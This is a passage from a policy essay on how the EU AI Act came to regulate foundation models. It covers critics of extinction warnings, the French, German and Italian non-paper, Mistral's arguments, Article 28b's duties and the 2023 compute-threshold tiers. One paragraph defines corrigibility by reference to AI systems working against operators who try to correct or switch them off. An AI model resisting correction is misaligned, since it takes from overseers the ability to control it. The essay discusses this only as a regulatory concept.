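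AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, called the doom scenarios a red herring. Its founder, Matthias Spielkamp, said they "steer away our attention and energy" towards risks he considered extremely unrealistic. His colleague Angela Müller thought a six-month pause would do nothing about harms already under way and would strengthen the monopoly of a few private companies over what counts as ethical AI.

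The extinction statement strengthened the suspicion because the heads of the leading companies had signed it. In Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction*, the researcher Sasha Luccioni described it as a way for companies such as OpenAI to draw public attention away from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. Bender added that such warnings make the technology look far more powerful than it is. On this view, a company that issues such a warning advertises its product and postpones awkward questions about it.

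AlgorithmWatch has since sharpened the argument about incentives. In September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* argued that discussing the risk of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term. If they build such a system and it stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about profits. By contrast, a duty to disclose training data or pay compensation for discrimination would cost them money next year.

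Müller and Spielkamp also attack the reasoning that puts extinction first. They trace it to longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions now. Longtermists compare risks by expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If someone counts a trillion future people, a 1 per cent chance of losing them comes to ten billion lives, more than the world's present population. No measure against biased hiring software could prevent a loss that large, and the calculation leaves out rights that people hold regardless of the total.

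This objection works against longtermism, but the extinction statement does not depend on longtermism. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, without counting any future people. Müller and Spielkamp's better point is that a probability of extinction, such as this 1 per cent, is the opinion of the experts who happened to answer a survey, whereas a coin's probability is a frequency that anyone can check by tossing it. The surveys behind Geese's 10 per cent have the same weakness.

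Müller and Spielkamp also argue from the importance of avoiding catastrophe. They say violations of rights can erode democracy, and that eroded democracies cooperate badly and so may fail to deal with an existential threat. If they are right, protecting rights now is also a precaution against the worst outcomes. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as a machine with the wrong goals, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. AlgorithmWatch has also changed its tone since 2023 and now says it takes long-term risks seriously, including those from ever more powerful models, so its case no longer depends on calling them unrealistic.

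### The reaction to von der Leyen's address

The critics' best example was von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement in September 2023. The Italian scholar Daniela Tafani sent the passage to a mailing list under the heading *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"* (2023). She called it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, but gave no argument for this. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of Parliament, criticized the president for enthusiasm rather than alarmism, complaining in *Von der Leyen has simply not understood the digital age* that she "uncritically cheers digitization".

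Much later, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism made a fuller version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades asking for more evidence that smoking was harmful. AI executives, he argued, instead talked up a danger that nobody could yet observe, so that discrimination and deepfakes would seem minor and only the companies building AI would seem able to control it. He noted that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 carried one out. He supposed that executives told this story because they noticed how well it worked, and thought they needed no secret meeting to agree on it.

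Kayser-Bril wrote that von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules of American companies "a few seconds" after quoting the extinction statement. But most of her plans for AI came in between, and she put the binding AI Act first, so the speech is weak evidence of capture. The critics do have a point about attention, because extinction was the only threat from AI that she named. She had just discussed disinformation and privacy, but as internet problems that Europe had already dealt with.

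The industry's reaction does not fit the charge well. The same day, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed Ursula von der Leyen's plans to cut red tape. But in DIGITALEUROPE's *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, listed the "pessimistic portrayal of AI" as a negative point. A trade body represents many firms that only want to sell or use AI, and a few leading developers may still have gained by looking both powerful and responsible, but the companies did not all agree. The theory also does not explain why the Future of Life Institute wanted duties on model makers well before the pause letter.

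The suspicion that von der Leyen gets her view of AI from company executives has lasted longer than the argument about extinction. In November 2025, more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw a claim that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200 a few days later. The signatories complained that she had repeated marketing as if it were evidence.

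### Where duties on models serve both concerns

A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Evidence that a recruiter's software ranks women lower doesn't show whether a later model will escape its makers' control, and making the later model safe would not give the rejected applicants their jobs. Some members raised both concerns in a single statement. Sirpa Pietikäinen, a Finnish member of the EPP, wrote that systems built mostly by white Western men could discriminate against women, older people and minorities. She also wrote that humans must keep control of algorithms and be able to dismantle them. Karol Karski, a Polish member of the ECR, listed discriminatory results alongside the lack of control over self-learning algorithms.

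The best support for this reply comes from the critics. In the text where it called the doom scenarios a red herring, AlgorithmWatch also endorsed five recommendations on general-purpose AI that Gebru, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and six other experts had written, and that another 55 experts and nine organisations had signed. The eight experts argued that the risks of these models "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", so the law must cover the whole product cycle, starting with development. They wanted to hold developers responsible for their data and design choices, and to stop them from shifting responsibility to customers with a standard disclaimer. Stuart Russell had told the committees much the same in 2022. Bender and her colleagues also wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

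People who thought extinction was a fantasy and people who feared it were therefore asking the same companies for similar things. A regulator who can see how a firm trained a model, and can hold the firm liable, can better deal with both existing and catastrophic harms. The reply holds for these duties, which is why Benifei could defend one chapter for two different reasons.

The argument is weaker on testing. An evaluator can check in a laboratory, before release, whether a model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Whether a hiring tool treats women fairly depends heavily on the employer's data, the applicants and how managers use the ranking, most of which the model's maker never sees. If a law tells companies to "test the model", someone must still choose the tests, and money spent on testing for weapons risks does little to detect discrimination. Gebru, Kak and their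 co-authors recognised part of this problem when they warned lawmakers against narrow methods that would turn evaluation into a "superficial checkbox exercise". Rights groups fought over the choice of tests in 2025, when experts were drafting the Code of Practice that tells model makers how to comply.

Rules on models also cannot address many existing harms. A police force can run facial recognition on cameras without a foundation model, so the ban Ernst wanted needs its own article. Testing a finished model will not show how much a company paid the people who labelled its data. Even excellent rules for foundation models left the main problems unsolved for members who cared most about borders, policing and the workplace.

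### Time and staff

Members had room for both subjects in June 2023, when they could add whatever a majority would accept. The trilogues left less room, because the same small teams had to settle the foundation-model rules and the limits on police use in a handful of meetings. Rights groups kept up the pressure throughout. In July, 150 organisations asked the institutions to put fundamental rights first, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023). Another letter called for fundamental rights impact assessments two weeks after von der Leyen's address, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI*.

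The day before the trilogue of 24 October, a further group of organisations wrote to the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), they asked them to resist pressure to weaken the rules on law enforcement, migration and national security. In the copy that Access Now circulated, they wrote that if a deal came at the expense of these protections, two and a half years of work "will have been for nothing". Their opponents were governments that wanted freedom for their police, rather than people worried about extinction. Negotiators may still concede on one chapter of a package deal to win on another, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Parliament gave up any protection for the sake of its foundation-model rules.

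Under the adopted Act, the Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses, so the time the Commission spends on model makers does not directly reduce the time national inspectors have. Both still need people who understand how these systems work, and there are few of them. Private money also influences what those people study. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had directed to AI safety research. That money did not come from any regulator's budget, but it pays for expertise in one kind of danger, and an inspector investigating a welfare office's fraud software will need different expertise.

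## The case for regulating uses and not the technology

Many who dismissed the extinction warnings still wanted duties on the companies that make foundation models. Other members, mostly from the liberals and the EPP, thought the law should stick to its original subject, how people use AI.

Their best argument is that a model harms nobody until somebody puts it to use, for example to decide who gets a loan. A regulator can check whether a lender refuses women more often than men with the same income. Checking whether a model is safe in general is harder, and in 2023 nobody had an agreed test for it. Rules on models would therefore be vague, and vague rules are expensive to obey. Google can spread the cost of lawyers over hundreds of millions of users, but a start-up in Paris or Heidelberg cannot. The lender would have to treat applicants fairly whether or not the model itself was regulated,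 so rules on models would raise costs for the developers Europe most wants to encourage without making loan applicants safer.

This argument holds only if rules on uses cover the danger and duties on developers add little further protection. In the June 2023 debate, MEPs mostly defended the first claim. Governments and companies took up the second that autumn.

### Members who put the use first

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur, told the chamber that opportunity and risk always lie in the application, according to the European Parliament's verbatim report. She called facial recognition very practical for unlocking a phone but wanted no place for it in the surveillance of public spaces. She said the negotiators had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI instead of bans or a high-risk label. That label would have subjected every chatbot, whatever its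 use, to the same requirements as exam-grading software. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member of the EPP, defended the same compromise in a written statement, describing an intermediate category with extra transparency duties and further safeguards once somebody used the model for something risky.

Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal, thought it was vital to distinguish between the technology and its uses. She said lawmakers were condemning risky practices, not AI itself. But she also cited ChatGPT as a case where rules on transparency and safe use were urgently needed.

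The Czech liberal Dita Charanzová went furthest. She saw AI as an opportunity and not a risk, and said that hitting your finger with a hammer is no reason to ban hammers or stop building houses. Her target was probably the ban on live facial recognition, since she had just mentioned fighting terrorism, and she agreed that people needed guidelines for using the tool wisely. The comparison is weak when applied to foundation models. A carpenter knows what a hammer will do, but according to the pause letter, even the makers of the newest models could not predict them. Charanzová added that nobody would have developed aeroplanes without taking a risk. A few speakers earlier, Alexandra Geese had used aeroplanes to argue for safety rules. The history of aviation supports both arguments, because pilots took the early risks and authorities learned from the accidents.

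Axel Voss of the EPP was mainly worried about Europe's economy. He said the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised both an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", and complained that only the trust was left, along with proposals he thought were driven by fear. He asked for cheaper compliance and more exemptions for small firms, but did not single out the rules on foundation models. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the ECR, wrote that the United Kingdom regulated AI at a tenth of the EU's cost. He gave no source, and there was no British AI law to compare with the Act, since the government had so far published only a white paper of principles.

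Nobody on this side supported a pause. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the EPP, asked the chamber to be realistic, because there would be no pauses or moratoria. This was more a prediction than an argument, and it proved correct. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said the task was to set up a clear framework and not to pause, "as one hears here and there". He also asked the negotiators for concrete answers on general-purpose AI, mainly labels on generated images, video and text.

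Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called the focus on use "the future-proof one". A ban on social scoring applies whatever software does the scoring, so lawmakers need not rewrite it when the software changes, while a definition of foundation models written in 2023 may soon be out of date. But the Commission's proposal had focused on use, and within two years Parliament had added a chapter to it in response to ChatGPT. Vestager praised that chapter in the same speech, so she evidently saw no contradiction between regulating uses and placing some duties on models.

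Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI presents an existential threat to humanity, and Yuval Noah Harari's that it could hack the operating system of civilisation. He neither endorsed nor rejected Hinton's claim. But he reminded members that AI had not created nuclear weapons, genocide or hate speech, and that people were "more than capable of moral collapse" without it. For that reason, he said, the law should focus on the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself.

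Whether his conclusion follows depends on the kind of threat. A law about intended use can address the danger of a government or a terrorist misusing a powerful tool, but not the danger of a system doing things nobody intended. One of Andrews's objections to facial recognition, in the first part of his speech, was mistaken identity, which is partly a fault of the technology. Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats, had earlier made that point about the same cameras, saying that a flawed technology is "flawed no matter who uses it".

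### The three governments' paper

In November 2023 the argument returned with much more powerful backers. Spain, which then held the Council Presidency, was working on a compromise with Parliament that put some duties on all foundation models and more on the most powerful ones. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint "non-paper", *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). A non-paper is an informal text that governments circulate without formally committing themselves. The three governments insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and wrote that the inherent risks lie in the application "rather than in the technology itself".

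They wanted the law to distinguish between a model and a general-purpose AI system, roughly the difference between a language model and the chatbot a company builds on it. Binding rules could apply to systems, but for foundation models they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles the G7 countries were drawing up.

The only mandatory part of this self-regulation was that each developer would have to publish a model card, a technical description of the model's abilities and limits. The governments suggested that the card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and other companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions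 at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct themselves.

The paper's strongest argument is that binding rules for foundation models would be "un-tested". No European regulator had any experience of evaluating a foundation model in 2023, and a bad test is harder to remove from a law than from a code of conduct. The rest of the paper is mostly assertion. The governments offered no evidence that risk lies only in the application. They did not fully believe it themselves, since they also wanted the codes to secure foundation models "against abuse", and only the company that trains a model can do much of that work. They also expected a model card to state an intended use, although they said a model's risks depend on how somebody later applies it. They did not mention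 extinction or loss of control.

Their other reasons were economic. They wanted European companies to emerge in the global AI race and feared unnecessary paperwork. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe must "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wants to play in the top league of AI, a remark that DailyAI repeated. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments also worried that rules for large providers alone would reduce trust in smaller European ones. That worry is in tension with their view of regulation as mainly a burden, because it assumes that customers prefer suppliers that have to follow rules.

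The paper threw the negotiations into disarray, as Fortune (2023) reported. It also publicly backed a campaign that European developers had been running for some time.

### What the developers wanted

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral AI, gave much of the reasoning that the governments left out. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he described his company's models as "middleware", "almost as a programming language", and said that the people who build applications should make them safe. In a November statement that Willison (2023) reposted, he argued that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He said that although criminals can write malware in the programming language C, governments don't regulate the language but ban the malware and strengthen the networks.

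The comparison with C leaves out the other side's worry, which is that firms build on foundation models whose behaviour they did not write. A program in C does what its author wrote, and another programmer can read it line by line, whereas a foundation model's behaviour comes from its maker's data and training. The engine isn't a good example for Mensch either, because aviation authorities approve engine types separately from the aircraft that carry them. He could fairly answer that they know what an aircraft engine will be used for, while a foundation model has many possible uses.

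Mensch had a stronger argument about incentives. In a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarises, he said regulators should press the makers of applications, who would then demand better models and put a "second order pressure" on companies like his. Carmakers put similar pressure on their suppliers when they refuse parts that would fail a safety inspection. The mechanism works if buyers can tell good models from bad ones and can switch to another supplier.

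The cost argument also has some merit. In *Grassroots innovation in open models*, the image-model company Stability AI complained that Parliament's text treated a powerful new model the same as a minor improvement to an old one, and that it would also cover models released only for research. The company wrote that a corporate developer with a large compliance department might cope, but it feared for small developers who share their work openly.

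It is less clear that the burden fell especially on Europeans, since American companies made much the same case. Google (2023) warned negotiators in October against overlapping layers of obligations, and argued that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a study of lobbying on the Act, says that large technology companies had earlier pressed the Council to leave compliance to "downstream deployers", the organisations that use a finished system. This arrangement suits any company that sells models, wherever it is based.

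Some European developers were willing to accept stricter rules than the three governments proposed. The German company Aleph Alpha, often mentioned alongside Mistral in the dispute, had joined a statement by a federation of AI associations on 24 October. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the signatories said that new requirements would raise costs and delay products, and they rejected the proposed definition of the strongest models. Yet they accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers who published their model and its risk analysis would have no further duties. The others would have to let approved outsiders attack the model before release and have independent auditors check it regularly afterwards. This is considerably stricter than a model card without sanctions. It would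 also have favoured companies that publish their models, as Mistral did with its first one.

Mensch has since softened his position. In March 2025 he thought the Act was premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, for the news service MLex). He spoke five months before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, so his remarks are weak evidence of how burdensome those duties are.

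### From the model to the job applicant

Opponents of the governments' paper replied that a company cannot take responsibility for a component it can neither inspect nor repair. Tegmark and Russell had made the same argument to the committees in 2022. *A law for foundation models* illustrates it with an example in which a European software firm builds GPT-4 into a program that sorts job applications, a city buys the program, and a resident applies for a job at city hall. The essay ends with a disclaimer that its views are not those of Parliament or the EPP group, which suggests that the author worked for one or the other. If it was the EPP group, then someone in Voss and Zarzalejos's own group thought that rules on uses were not enough.

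| Who | What they can examine | What Parliament's text of June 2023 required or gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Training data, design, the model itself | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the model, document it |
| Suppliers of other tools and parts | Their own component | Share information with the software firm under a written agreement |
| Software firm | How the finished program ranks people | Meet all the requirements for high-risk systems |
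| City | Its own applicants and decisions | Follow the rules for users of high-risk AI and assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Applicant | The decision | Transparency, and a right to an explanation |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the city is in Slovakia. The model has learned mostly from English text, so it reads English applications more accurately than Slovak ones, and a good candidate who writes in Slovak drops down the list. The essay mentions this language bias, noting that more than 60 per cent of websites are in English. The software firm can find the fault by submitting the same application in both languages, and it can try to compensate, perhaps by translating everything first. But it cannot see how much Slovak text the maker used in training or whether the maker ever measured the gap, and it cannot retrain the model from scratch. If the maker changes the model,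 the firm has to test it again.

Under the Commission's original proposal, the firm, not the model's maker, would be responsible for all this. Under the three governments' paper, the firm would get a model card, which might not include a study of bias in Slovak. If the card was poor, the firm could complain to the governance body but would then have to wait for it to act. Parliament wanted the maker to look for foreseeable discrimination before release, with help from independent experts, and to pass on its findings.

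The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small and young firms, said on 30 November that it agreed with the three governments about keeping the law's focus on applications, but warned that firms without enough documentation face "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage". It said some would stop using the technology, while others would turn to the few developers rich enough to promise to pay their customers' legal claims, which would make the largest companies stronger still. The association therefore asked for a short, clear list of duties that model makers owe to the firms that build on their models. Its members included both model makers and firms that build on models, so it had less reason than Mistral or Google to favour one group over the other.

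Others objected to the lack of penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* pointed out that the Commission could do nothing when X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. An article on the German legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the governments' plan would shift compliance and liability costs to thousands of downstream users, agencies and small firms, and dismissed the plan as little more than a declaration. That dismissal was a little unfair, because the governments did propose a body that could check the model cards. However, the body could not have punished anyone for a bad card, at least at first.

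In a discussion paper in late November, Parliament's negotiators also argued that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems" (quoted in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, 2023). They wanted binding transparency rules for all general-purpose models and further duties for some. Breton, who had stressed in June that the law should address the risks of particular applications, now said that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest."

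The supply-chain argument shows that somebody upstream has to disclose what only they know, but not that rules on the model would have saved the Slovak applicant. A maker cannot test every language for every kind of job, and the firm and the city still have to check their own results. A defender of the governments' paper could add that a firm which cannot get answers about a model should buy a different one, which is the second-order pressure Mensch described. But GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so few companies could offer an equivalent, and a firm of twenty people has little influence over any of them. Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association both accepted the need for disclosure, as did the three governments by backing model cards. They disagreed about whether a regulator should be able to enforce it.

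The case for regulating uses is much weaker for dangers that do not come through a software firm or a city. A criminal who asks a model for help with malware is his own deployer, and will not carry out an impact assessment. A law can punish him afterwards, but only the model's maker can build it to refuse. A second article on Verfassungsblog, published days after the December deal, listed malware and help for biological or chemical terrorism among the reasons to require red-teaming of every foundation model. It added that poor security in a model can open a back door into every product that uses it. These risks are also the closest to those in the extinction statement, and neither Mensch's C comparison nor the governments' paper does much to address them.

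Hahn and Voss, who had both wanted a lighter law, later defended its requirements for models. In March 2025 they joined other current and former members in a letter protesting that a draft of the Code of Practice presented mandatory tests of models as voluntary (Voss, Clune and colleagues, 2025).

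## Whether to regulate all foundation models or only the strongest

In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of all foundation models, so OpenAI and a start-up with ten employees would have faced the same article of the law. The Act that Parliament approved nine months later is stricter for the makers of the strongest models than for the rest. Negotiators made this change in the trilogues, mostly in the eight weeks before the deal of December 2023, and they revised the criteria for identifying the strongest models up to the last days.

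### The draft of April 2023

Parliament's negotiators already had draft rules for foundation models when twelve members promised such rules on 17 April 2023. *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), an internal text from 14 April, covers every "foundational model", regardless of how its maker distributes it. Some of its rules were stricter than anything Parliament later adopted.

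A company would have had to involve independent experts in finding and reducing its model's risks. It would also have had to run "know your business customer" checks. Before a firm could build on the model, the company would have had to collect the firm's name, address, identity document and company register entry, along with a promise to use the model lawfully. Afterwards it would have had to check customers at random to see what they were doing with the model, and report serious incidents to the national authorities.

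By June, the negotiators had removed the customer checks and the incident reports from the article. The checks would have shown who a model's customers were, which no test before release can do. But the April draft also applied to open-source models, and a company that lets anyone download its model has no list of customers. For such companies, the checks would have come close to a ban. That may be why the negotiators dropped them, though this is a guess.

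### The votes of May and June 2023

The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted the whole report on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, The Left was the only group that did not support it, while the ECR and Identity and Democracy were split. Makers of foundation models who broke the rules could have been fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, a third of the maximum in the Commission's proposal.

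The plenary also approved the text on 14 June, with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. In both votes about four members in five supported the text. But they were voting on hundreds of amendments at once, and the only separate committee vote that Agence Europe reported was on biometric identification, so the totals are poor evidence of how many members cared about foundation models or had read the article about them.

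### The seven duties in Article 28b

That article was number 28b in the amendments that the European Parliament adopted. A company had to comply with it before it put a foundation model on the market, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The article had no exemption for small firms and no threshold of size or strength. Every maker had to:

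- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that it could not remove
- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and possible bias
- design the model for "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test it extensively
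- reduce the use of energy and other resources, once technical standards for this existed, and make consumption measurable
- write documentation and instructions that would let firms building on the model meet their own duties
- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

The company also had to keep its documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Makers of models for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, also had to tell people about the use of AI, train the model with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Tudorache and Clune spoke mostly about duties like these in the plenary, although such duties have the least to do with the pause letter.

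"Corrigibility" is the word in the article that comes closest to the letter's warning about losing control. Researchers who study that danger call an AI system corrigible if its operators can correct it or switch it off without the system working against them. Parliament did not define the word in Article 28b, and readers new to the term would probably think it meant that engineers can fix the model's mistakes. In 2023 there was no agreed test for corrigibility in either sense, and Parliament left it to future standards and benchmarks to set an appropriate level.

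The duty to use outside experts became weaker between April and June. In April the negotiators had written that companies must find and reduce risks "with the involvement of independent experts". The June text put those words after "appropriate methods such as", which made outside experts one example of an appropriate method. A company with a convincing method of its own could have done without them.

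The article would not have stopped anyone from releasing a dangerous model either. A developer that found a risk it could not remove would have had to document it, but could then have released the model. A regulator might have objected that the model lacked an appropriate level of safety, but would have had to argue this without a definition of what level was appropriate. The article also covered only foreseeable risks, whereas the signatories of the pause letter were most worried about systems whose behaviour nobody could predict.

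### The AI Office and large training runs

Parliament wanted to create an AI Office with its own legal personality, a seat in Brussels and a management board on which each member state would have one vote and the Commission would sit without a vote. The office would have monitored foundation models, met regularly with their makers and advised on "emerging systemic threats" from AI, among many other tasks.

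The office's most unusual task concerned training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It had to publish guidelines on how much compute makes a "large training run", record and monitor the large runs it knew of, and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models, with policy options. The negotiators' April draft had defined such a run as the production of a powerful model with computing resources "above a very high threshold", without giving a number.

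A company that carried out a large training run had no extra duties, and Article 28b did not oblige it to announce the run. Under the April draft, it would have entered the computing power and training time in the EU database only when it registered the finished model, so the office would often have learned of a run after it was over. Parliament's text therefore included computing power, a rough measure of a model's strength, but used it only for keeping records. In the autumn, the negotiators tied duties to it.

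### Spain's tiers

The first trilogue began on the evening of the plenary vote, according to *Trilogues begin about rules for safe and transparent AI in the EU*. It was probably a formal opening, because a week later Benifei gave 18 July as the date of the first political negotiations. He wanted to use that session to have parts of the law apply early, perhaps only to generative AI, according to Mangin's *Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation*. By July the institutions had agreed on the easier subjects, such as the duties of companies that make or use high-risk systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). They left foundation models until the autumn.

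The Council had initially wanted rules for general-purpose systems that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, with the details left to the Commission. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that a provider could have escaped these rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Parliament, by contrast, had wanted to regulate the model itself, before anybody had built anything on it.

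Spain, which held the Council Presidency from July, had to find a middle position. On 17 October it sent the other governments a paper of possible compromises for the trilogue a week later. Euractiv reported the tiered approach in *EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023). According to the European AI Forum, Spain proposed transparency duties for all foundation models, additional requirements for "very capable" ones and a further tier for general-purpose AI systems. The Forum's members disliked the definition of the strongest models.

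After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close. The negotiators were now discussing "high-impact" models but had not agreed on what made a model high-impact, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

Parliament gave up the principle that every foundation model should have the same duties, but the lowest tier of rules still covered every model. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) therefore overstated the change when it concluded that Parliament had abandoned its plan for rules covering all foundation models without exception.

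Accounts differ on whose idea the tiers were. Agence Europe attributed them to the Spanish Presidency, while Bareis (2023), writing for the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, credited Parliament and the Presidency together. By December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, was describing a two-tier plan from the Commission that Spain supported. The accounts are consistent if they refer to different weeks. Spain set out the tiers in writing in October, and Parliament's lead negotiators suggested criteria for the top tier in early November, as Euractiv reported. The Commission rewrote the plan later that month.

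Spain followed up with a draft legal text on 5 November and a proposal on enforcement two days later. The Commission alone would investigate the makers of foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model. It would have to use adversarial evaluations, or red-teaming, for high-impact models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). This requirement was firmer than anything in Article 28b, but Spain wanted the Commission to enforce it, while Parliament had wanted an independent body.

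### The breakdown in November

According to DLA Piper, the talks collapsed on 10 November after larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach. Bareis names Germany, France and Italy. The three governments gave their reasons, which concerned innovation and the principle of regulating uses, in a joint paper dated 18 November. Fortune blamed that paper for throwing the negotiations into disarray, but they had already been stuck for eight days.

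Three governments could do this because of the way the Council votes. The Presidency negotiates for all the member states, but a qualified majority must accept the result, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so with one more government they could block any text that Spain negotiated.

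Parliament reacted angrily. "This is a declaration of war," an anonymous official told Euractiv, in a report that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reproduces. The shadow rapporteurs cancelled a meeting on 20 November, according to Table.Media's *MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023). Table.Media thought a qualified majority for statutory rules was now out of reach. The Spanish Presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, thought negotiators should be open to changing the rules as long as they preserved transparency, according to *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023) by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Her position left room for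 an agreement without the stricter tier.

The Commission proposed a compromise on Sunday 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It kept the tiers, applied them to "general purpose AI", and introduced codes of practice for models with "systemic risks". In January 2024 Kutterer described the proposal as still not publicly available, though she credited it with guiding the final agreement. The codes were a concession to the three governments, which had asked for codes of conduct, and the tiers were a concession to Parliament. Whether the result was closer to law or to self-regulation depended on the consequences for a company that ignored the codes.

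The concession did not immediately break the deadlock. Council experts discussed foundation models on 21 and 23 November. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council met on 27 November, nine days before the last planned trilogue, but made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### The text of 28 November

The next day Spain sent the national ambassadors a full compromise text, with a note in which the Council of the EU asked what they could accept. According to the note, Parliament and the Council had regulated different parts of the supply chain but seemed to have "the same concerns and objectives".

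Spain now proposed to presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations, which would take about three years on a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second. A model could also enter the top tier through its reach, which Spain would presume to be significant once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. The AI Office could add other models on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A company would have two weeks to notify the Commission that its model qualified, and could try to show that the model was harmless despite meeting the criteria.

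Every maker of a general-purpose model, strong or weak, had to evaluate it with standard methods, document it, and give firms building on it the information they needed. Makers also had to respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content, and mark synthetic images, sound and text so that machines could detect them. Makers of models with systemic risk also had to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and help the Commission draw up codes of practice.

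Much of the text seems to have been written with France, Germany and Italy in mind. In a footnote, the Presidency promised to mention model cards, the only compulsory element in the three governments' paper. It also assured ambassadors that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". Companies could show compliance by following an approved code of practice, and those that didn't had to prove to the Commission that they met the duties in some other way. Under the three governments' paper, a company that ignored its code faced no penalty at first, whereas under Spain's text it still had the legal duty.

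The ambassadors discussed the subject again on 1 December. That day, Stanford CRFM described the Council as still divided, with Spain pushing for two tiers and the three governments for self-regulation.

### The deal of December

The final trilogue opened on 6 December. On the 7th the Presidency distributed another version of the text, which the French news service Contexte leaked. Kutterer based her analysis of the deal on this version because no official one was public when she wrote. She dates the agreement to 8 December, while Parliament's history of the file gives the 9th, probably because the talks ended around midnight.

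Over nine days, changes to Spain's text had enlarged the top tier and reduced the duties of companies outside it. The threshold for training compute had fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 between the two figures. A model no longer entered the tier automatically because of its number of business users, though the Commission could take that number into account. The duty to evaluate a model now applied only to the top tier.

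| Date in 2023 | Author | How to recognise a strong model | Duties for every model | Extra duties for the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament | No tier, but the AI Office records large training runs | The seven in Article 28b | None |
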